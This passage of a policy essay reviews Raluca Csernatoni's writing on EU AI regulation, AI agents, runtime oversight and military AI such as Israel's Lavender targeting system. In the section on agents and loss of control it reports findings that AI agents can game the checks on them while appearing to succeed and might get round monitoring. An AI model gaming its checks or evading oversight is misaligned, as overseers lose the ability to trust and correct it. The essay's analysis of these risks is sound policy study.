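- The EU should invest far more public money in AI, in ways that attract private capital and keep promising start-ups from moving abroad or selling to foreign buyers.
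- It should build EuroStack, a proposed European digital infrastructure that runs from chips to cloud services and software.
- It should adopt a common framework for dual-use AI, with shared criteria for identifying civilian systems that have military or security uses, licences for risky ones, and coordinated export controls.

The dual-use framework is the most distinctive proposal because it would address a gap in the AI Act. The call for investment does not specify a budget. To support EuroStack, she cites an open letter from nearly a hundred industry leaders, including Airbus and the French cloud company OVHcloud. Some of these companies could win contracts if the EU followed their advice, which is the kind of interest she looked for in her work on drones.

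Csernatoni's funding advice already conflicted with her criticism of the AI race in her March 2024 paper, and her call for "European AI champions" deepens the conflict. In the 2025 paper she describes France and the Commission as eager to join a "global AI arms race", yet she asks for an "aggressive industrial policy" and says Europe needs both civilian and military AI. Her dual-use framework would restrain military AI. But if she wants Europe to have reliable suppliers rather than to win the race, American venture capital is the wrong benchmark.

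### What happened to the rules

The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022, announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposal, and later withdrew it. The directive would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm, so that victims would not have to prove exactly how an AI system had hurt them. Critics thought it would overlap with existing laws and create uncertainty. Csernatoni objects that victims have "risks without rights" without the directive, because the AI Act mainly governs what companies may put on the market, whereas the directive dealt with compensation afterwards.

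That goes too far, because the EU had already revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new version applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, which are much the same gaps that Csernatoni names. Someone injured by a faulty AI-controlled machine would therefore have a claim under the directive, but someone unfairly rejected by hiring software would have to rely on other laws.

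*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can generally keep selling a high-risk system without meeting these duties if it was on the market before the relevant date and they don't significantly change its design.

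The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. But it did not change the national security exemption, and it added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

Csernatoni had warned that the EU might dismantle its rules before they had a chance to work. Postponement is milder, but the EU did delay some of the Act's central duties before they applied. The postponed duties include the Act's conditions for searching recorded footage, so the delay also affects surveillance.

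### AI agents and oversight after sale

On 6 July 2026, three weeks before the Omnibus came into force, Csernatoni and her Carnegie colleague Pawlak published a different criticism of the EU's approach, *When AI Agents Attack*. They argue that EU rules concentrate on approving products before sale, while the danger from AI agents arises in use (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026). An AI agent plans and acts with little human direction, choosing a software tool, using it, checking the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes dozens of times in a row.

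Conventional software usually behaves the same way each time, so a test before sale is a fair guide to what it will do later. An agent's behaviour depends on its inputs, tools and memory, so one that passes a test today may act less safely next month. Agents also work with permission inside an organisation's systems, and defences against intruders may not help if someone misdirects one.

The paper describes several incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a hacking campaign. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026 and within days had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, controlled by about 17,000 people. A configuration error on the site exposed private messages and access credentials. In February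 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had for weeks let its office assistant summarise confidential emails.

Csernatoni and Pawlak want what they call runtime oversight, meaning that organisations would monitor and limit agents after deployment. Organisations would:

- decide in advance what an agent may access and do
- record its actions
- require human approval for sensitive steps
- report serious failures
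- suspend an agent whose behaviour changes

Csernatoni and Pawlak want minimum security requirements for AI agents in critical sectors. They want ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to lead coordination with national response teams. They also want checks on who can obtain the computing, hosting and payment services that a hostile operation needs.

They somewhat overstate the contrast with current law. The AI Act already requires logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control under the EU's voluntary code of practice. But an ordinary office agent may not count as high-risk, and the Omnibus has delayed the duties on logs and human oversight. A hospital also can't rely on a developer's precautions to decide which files its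 own agent should be able to open.

### Loss of control

Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that agents could become "semi-independent threat actors" that people struggle to trace, redirect or shut down. They think this could happen if an agent pursues the wrong aims, an attacker manipulates it, or failures spread among many agents. Treating loss of control as a practical security problem is a marked change for Csernatoni, who in 2024 had discussed fears about superintelligence mainly as narratives that serve someone's interests.

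None of the incidents shows an agent escaping human control. People directed the hacking campaign, and the Moltbook and Microsoft cases began with ordinary technical mistakes. The paper's better evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that agents with flexible tools can exploit loopholes and game the checks on them while appearing to succeed. An agent with no wish to escape can still be hard to control if getting round a rule helps it finish a task.

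This is also a problem for runtime oversight, because an agent might learn to get round monitoring too. Human supervisors may also be too slow. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that enforcement may have to be partly automated, which raises the question of who controls the defensive agents. Strict limits on access are probably the most dependable part of their proposal, because they can reduce the damage even when nobody notices the problem in time.

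### Dependence on American models

European organisations also rely on American companies for many of the models behind these agents. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws, and gave access to selected organisations that maintain critical software. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out a simulated network intrusion from start to finish, though it struggled against a well-defended system. Anthropic's decision gave defenders time to fix flaws, but it also let one American company decide which organisations could prepare first.

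When Csernatoni and Pawlak published their paper in July, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. The shutdown was temporary, and by November 2026 Anthropic had a newer public model, Fable 5.2. The shutdown still supports their argument, because a European organisation that relied on either model would have lost access regardless of EU law, and runtime oversight, which can limit the harm a model causes, could not have replaced it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier that year also supports their argument.

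Their answer is "asymmetric resilience". Europe would invest in AI-supported defence, backup systems and the ability to restore essential services quickly, rather than try to match the offensive cyber power of the United States or China. This is more modest than building AI champions, and it comes closer to defining how much capacity Europe needs. But AI-supported defence also depends on capable models, and for now the strongest public ones are American.

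## Military AI and European defence technology, 2021 to 2026

The EU influences military technology mainly through funding. In *The EU's Defense Ambitions*, Csernatoni (2021) attributes decisions about where that money goes to a "European defense technological and industrial complex", a network of EU institutions, arms companies, lobby groups and experts. The name adapts "military-industrial complex", the older term for close ties between armed forces, politicians and arms makers, and she says she uses it polemically.

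Her main evidence is who sat on the Commission's advisory groups. A 2003 group on security research included Thales, BAE Systems and the forerunners of Airbus and Leonardo. Its report described what an EU research programme should do, and the next year the Commission called for one. A 2015 group on defence research again included Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo's forerunner, and its report helped set the priorities of the trial research programme that preceded the European Defence Fund. Leonardo then led that programme's largest project, on naval surveillance, which received about €35 million. Airbus, Dassault and Leonardo received a direct award of €100 million for a drone from the trial programme for equipment.

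This overlap suggests influence but doesn't prove it. Few European companies can build a large military drone, so the same companies would probably be among both the advisers and the winners under any system. Comparing the advisers' proposals with the Commission's earlier plans would show how much the advisers changed those plans.

Csernatoni also finds parliamentary scrutiny weak. Civil society groups and national parliaments were largely absent from the advisory groups, and the European Parliament had little technical expertise. In 2014 the Parliament had itself set up a €1.4 million pilot project, the first defence research in the EU budget, when the Commission showed little interest. Michael Gahler, the MEP who led that effort, also belonged to the 2015 advisory group and, when Csernatoni wrote, was president of the Kangaroo Group, a forum she describes as dominated by the defence industry.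 Giving the Parliament more power would therefore not guarantee more independent scrutiny.

By 2025 the EU was also trying to attract private investors to defence. Csernatoni told E-International Relations that investors put money into defence when they see clarity, speed and scale. New EU guidance gives pension funds more clarity by treating some dual-use and defensive projects as socially sustainable. The Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package of simpler rules, is meant to shorten the wait for contracts. Security Action for Europe (SAFE), an EU loan scheme for defence purchases, offers companies the prospect of several years of orders.

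She thinks these changes could bring strategic autonomy closer. But she asks whether procedures that bypass the European Parliament give up democratic oversight for speed, and whether subsidies will revive rivalry between national industries. Discussing start-ups and venture capital in *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?*, a January 2026 episode of Carnegie Europe's podcast Europe Inside Out, she also asks who will control the data, software and computing power that European armies come to depend on.

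### Ukraine as an "AI war lab"

Much of the enthusiasm for start-ups comes from Ukraine. Csernatoni calls the country an "AI war lab", a phrase she takes from the *Time* journalist Vera Bergengruen. Her March 2024 paper lists Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Clearview AI among the companies that have worked with Ukrainian forces. The companies can test AI, drones and facial recognition in combat, while Ukraine gets help against the invasion and a chance to build up its own technology sector.

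Csernatoni's worry begins with what the scholar Marijn Hoijtink calls "prototype warfare", in which armies use experimental systems that are not yet stable. Ukrainian teams may change a system weekly or even daily, so a safety or legal review could cover a version that soldiers no longer use.

Private companies also hold much of the code and data. After an unlawful strike, investigators might need information from a ministry, a software company and a volunteer engineer, and Csernatoni says they have no common duty to provide it. The companies can use their wartime data to develop products for export. She expects governments to find it hard to prohibit a weapon once it has a reputation as "battle-tested".

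The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines partly supports Csernatoni's view. Governments agreed to the ban after the mines had been in use for decades, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Wide use of a weapon therefore doesn't rule out a ban, though the states that value the weapon most may stay outside it.

Csernatoni accepts that Ukraine faces existential pressure and doesn't ask it to stop experimenting. She wants arms-exporting governments to write binding reviews into their licences. She also calls for safety checks before use, audits after strikes and public reports of incidents. She wants humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, to cover how algorithms are designed and where their training data comes from.

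### The 2024 proposal and the UN talks

In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024) looks for an international approach to governing military AI. She argues that the UN talks are too narrow because they concentrate on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Armies also use AI for intelligence, planning, logistics and cyber defence.

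Other initiatives cover more but are not binding. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023. Csernatoni likes that the summits bring companies and researchers together with governments, but their norms are voluntary and often abstract. The United States used the first summit to launch its own declaration on responsible military AI, which she reads partly as a response to China. NATO also has principles, but each government decides how to comply with them, as she pointed out in the 2025 interview.

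Csernatoni doubts that nuclear arms control offers a ready template for AI. AI models are much easier to copy than warheads, and an office and an army can use the same model. She grants that a lack of global rules would be a crucial concern if AI threatened human extinction, but she finds "mission creep", the military use of systems designed for civilian tasks, more troubling. She gives no estimate of either risk to support that ranking. Governments also do not have to choose which risk to address, since controls on how armies adopt powerful models could reduce both.

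Csernatoni proposes that the EU build a coalition for global rules. The EU would adopt a strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and its own framework for military and dual-use AI, with risk levels like those in the AI Act. She argues that national rules are not enough because the effects of military AI cross borders, and that the European Defence Fund shows governments can cooperate on defence.

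Csernatoni concedes the obvious obstacle, that defence is not an EU competence. Some of the governments she hopes to persuade also insisted on the military exemption in the AI Act, which she wants the EU to use as leverage. They are willing to share costs through the Defence Fund, but that is easier than accepting limits on how their armies fight.

Conditions on EU funding look more practical. The regulation that created the Defence Fund already bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. Similar conditions could cover software that recommends targets, but they would not apply to weapons that governments pay for themselves.

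The UN talks in November 2026 were a hard test of her larger ambition. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention governing the talks has 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. After a week in Geneva, the member states agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding.

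Before the meeting, seven countries, only three of them EU members, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists the seven as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

The result supports Csernatoni's complaint about weak international rules, but it also counts against her remedy. A large coalition already existed, but it lacked the consent of major arms producers, which the EU has no obvious way to obtain. Some observers want a separate process outside the UN framework, which could produce a treaty sooner, though probably without those producers. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* asks whether such agreements change anything in practice when the most powerful countries openly sideline them.

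Even a binding treaty might not cover some of the systems that worry Csernatoni most. A treaty limited to weapons that act without human control would probably exclude software that recommends a target for a person to approve.

### "The Fog of AI War"

In *The Fog of AI War*, a commentary from April 2026, Csernatoni (2026) begins with what military AI does well. It lets armies send machines into danger ahead of soldiers, and it can coordinate air defences fast enough to stop ballistic missiles. In Ukraine, she writes, AI retrained on battlefield data has raised drones' engagement rates. Israeli systems assign batteries to incoming Iranian missiles so that defenders don't waste interceptors. She also says that LUCAS, a new American attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, is more precise than the original and does less harm to civilians, though she gives no figures.

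She objects to such speed in decisions to kill. The "fog of war" traditionally means that commanders have too little information, but Csernatoni thinks AI creates a new fog by producing scores and lists of targets faster than anyone can assess them. A list looks precise even when nobody can explain how the system produced it. Officers still approve each strike, but without what she calls *meaningful human judgement*, which means that a person has enough time and information to assess a machine's recommendation and can, in practice, reject it.

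Csernatoni's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled militants. She writes that analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. The figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts The Guardian had also received. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer gives "20 seconds" as a description of a personal routine, not as an average across analysts. The officers' accounts, as Fortune (2024) summarises them, do also describe checks that took only seconds.

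The Israeli army called Lavender "simply a database" and rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also told The Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives. These statements don't settle the matter, because a database can still drive decisions if officers rarely question it. The officers said they treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision", according to the investigation as quoted by UPI (2024).

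Fortune could not verify their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy, but says outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

The officers said that Lavender was about 90 per cent accurate and that its list reached 37,000 people. If those figures are right and the rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, which is a serious error rate in itself. Spending twenty minutes on each name instead of twenty seconds would take roughly 12,300 hours, or about five weeks for sixty analysts working full time. More careful identity checks therefore depended largely on having enough staff.

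Csernatoni's argument about speed explains mistaken targets better than it explains deaths that commanders had decided to accept. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the army combined its targeting systems with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, and that one system tracked people so that the army could strike them at home with their families. Even with more time, an analyst could carefully confirm a target's identity and still approve a strike that killed the target's children, if the rules allowed it.

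She also thinks responsibility "disappears" as it spreads among developers, officials, operators and commanders. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University who joined her on the podcast, is less pessimistic. Dorsey says a commander who chooses to use a system answers for its effects, and she wants legal checks to start when engineers design it. On this view, someone is already legally responsible, and the difficulty is proving what that person knew and could have prevented.

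### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Csernatoni blames American policy for part of the problem. Anthropic insisted on guardrails against the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. She writes that the resulting dispute ended with the Pentagon designating the company a supply chain risk. She takes this to mean that Washington sees ethical limits on military AI as obstacles to innovation rather than conditions for lawful use.

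A defender of the Pentagon could reply that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its army operates. Csernatoni has some sympathy with that principle, since she often warns about the power of technology companies. In her 2024 article she criticised OpenAI for lifting its ban on military uses of its models. The weakness in both cases is that a company's rules can protect people only while the company keeps them and the customer accepts them. Csernatoni argues for European rules because limits set by law would be more dependable.

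### Would slower forces lose?

Csernatoni wants Europe to accept that "some targeting cycles must remain slow". She argues that military doctrine should treat time for a person to examine and overrule a recommendation as a strategic asset, and that the EU should set enforceable limits on the design, purchase, export and use of military AI.

She doesn't say which decisions should be slow, but her examples suggest that it depends on the time available and the risk to civilians. A crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time to deliberate, and an interceptor aimed at a missile rarely threatens civilians. An army deciding whether to bomb a house can often wait. Cases in between are harder, such as a drone that has lost contact with its operator and has a moving vehicle in view.

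An army could also test whether its pause is more than a formality by recording how often reviewers reject recommendations, and by adding known errors to their queue during exercises to see how many they catch.

The strongest reply comes from countries close to Russia. In an October brief, the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia (ICDS, 2026) argues that countries that successfully adopt new military technology gain an advantage over those that fall behind. It cites the contest between Russian and Ukrainian drones and warns that Europe risks trailing in AI. It wants Europe to develop "neo-primes", young companies like the American firms Palantir and Anduril that supply AI for intelligence, targeting and command.

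Csernatoni accepts that adversaries will use military AI whatever democracies decide, and that Europe must keep experimenting, but argues that faster is not always better. In the podcast she describes much of the technology as "brittle", and she fears that people will trust it too much. She also points out that "Europe is not at war", so copying Ukraine's emergency methods could make them normal without the legal safeguards that peacetime allows.

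That is a good reason to write rules now, but it doesn't show that the rules would last through a war. Armies train in peacetime for how they expect to fight, and if a pause got soldiers killed, there would be immediate pressure to drop it.

Distinguishing between adopting AI quickly and attacking quickly resolves part of the disagreement. An army can buy a system this year and still set it to wait for a person's approval before attacking. This distinction is compatible with a November brief from ICDS (2026), which urges European allies to speed up the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI and to be able to manage without American models. The brief also says that Europe, unlike the United States, does not regard speed as an end in itself.

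The remaining conflict concerns fast-moving battles in which waiting may mean losing the target or the unit. Neither Csernatoni nor ICDS offers evidence on how often that happens. Militaries could collect some in exercises by comparing the losses, successful strikes and mistaken strikes of units with and without a compulsory pause.

### What is the technology for?

In June 2026, Csernatoni argued in the Carnegie Europe commentary *Europe Needs a Strategy for its Turn to New Defense Tech* that the EU was funding drones, AI and other military technology without saying what kind of war they were meant for. She considered its projects for drones, the eastern border, missile defence and satellites necessary, but thought they made it clearer how Europe might absorb an attack than how it would take the initiative. She wanted the EU's forthcoming security strategy to fill this gap.

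Csernatoni also doesn't specify which war Europe should prepare for. Defending the Baltic states without American help would require different equipment from a mission in Africa, and her commentary doesn't choose between such cases. The EU may not be able to make that choice itself, because several governments insist that decisions about military capabilities belong to them and to NATO.

Csernatoni says Europe lacks "strategic conversion", the ability to move technology responsibly between civilian and military use. For instance, a commercial AI model might help an army analyse satellite images, and improvements made for the army might later benefit civilian companies. This is a marked change from her early drone research and from her 2021 paper, which called the dual-use label a "loophole and backdoor" for military projects in civilian research programmes. She now supports such transfers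 if they are "bounded and accountable", and warns against turning every start-up, laboratory and data space into a defence asset. She doesn't say in the commentary who would decide when a project had exceeded those bounds.

Csernatoni calls dependence "the harder issue". She cites an estimate that the EU imports around 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure, but rejects full self-sufficiency as unaffordable and undesirable. "The point is leverage", she writes, meaning that Europe should be able to keep operating and deciding when a supplier becomes unreliable. The EU would work out where it must have its own computing power or AI models, where it needs guaranteed access to satellites, and where trusted partners are good enough. This is a better answer than her earlier calls for investment to the question of how much Europe should build on its own.

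"Resilience" would be a better word than "leverage" for what she describes, because backup systems help Europe withstand pressure but give it no means of applying any. To have leverage, Europe needs other countries to depend on it, as chipmakers depend on the Dutch company ASML for their most advanced machines. A strategy aimed at leverage would strengthen a few such positions as well as reduce Europe's own weak points.

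In *War economy vs European Silicon Valley?*, Mawdsley and Martins suggest why the EU has not stated a purpose. They find that supporters of mass rearmament and supporters of disruptive technology disagree about time, financing and the nature of defence innovation, although the two visions can coexist. They see competing strategies rather than the missing strategy Csernatoni describes. If they are right, the vagueness may be useful to the Commission, because a document that said which war the EU was preparing for and ranked the weapons it needed would also show which governments and companies stood to lose money.
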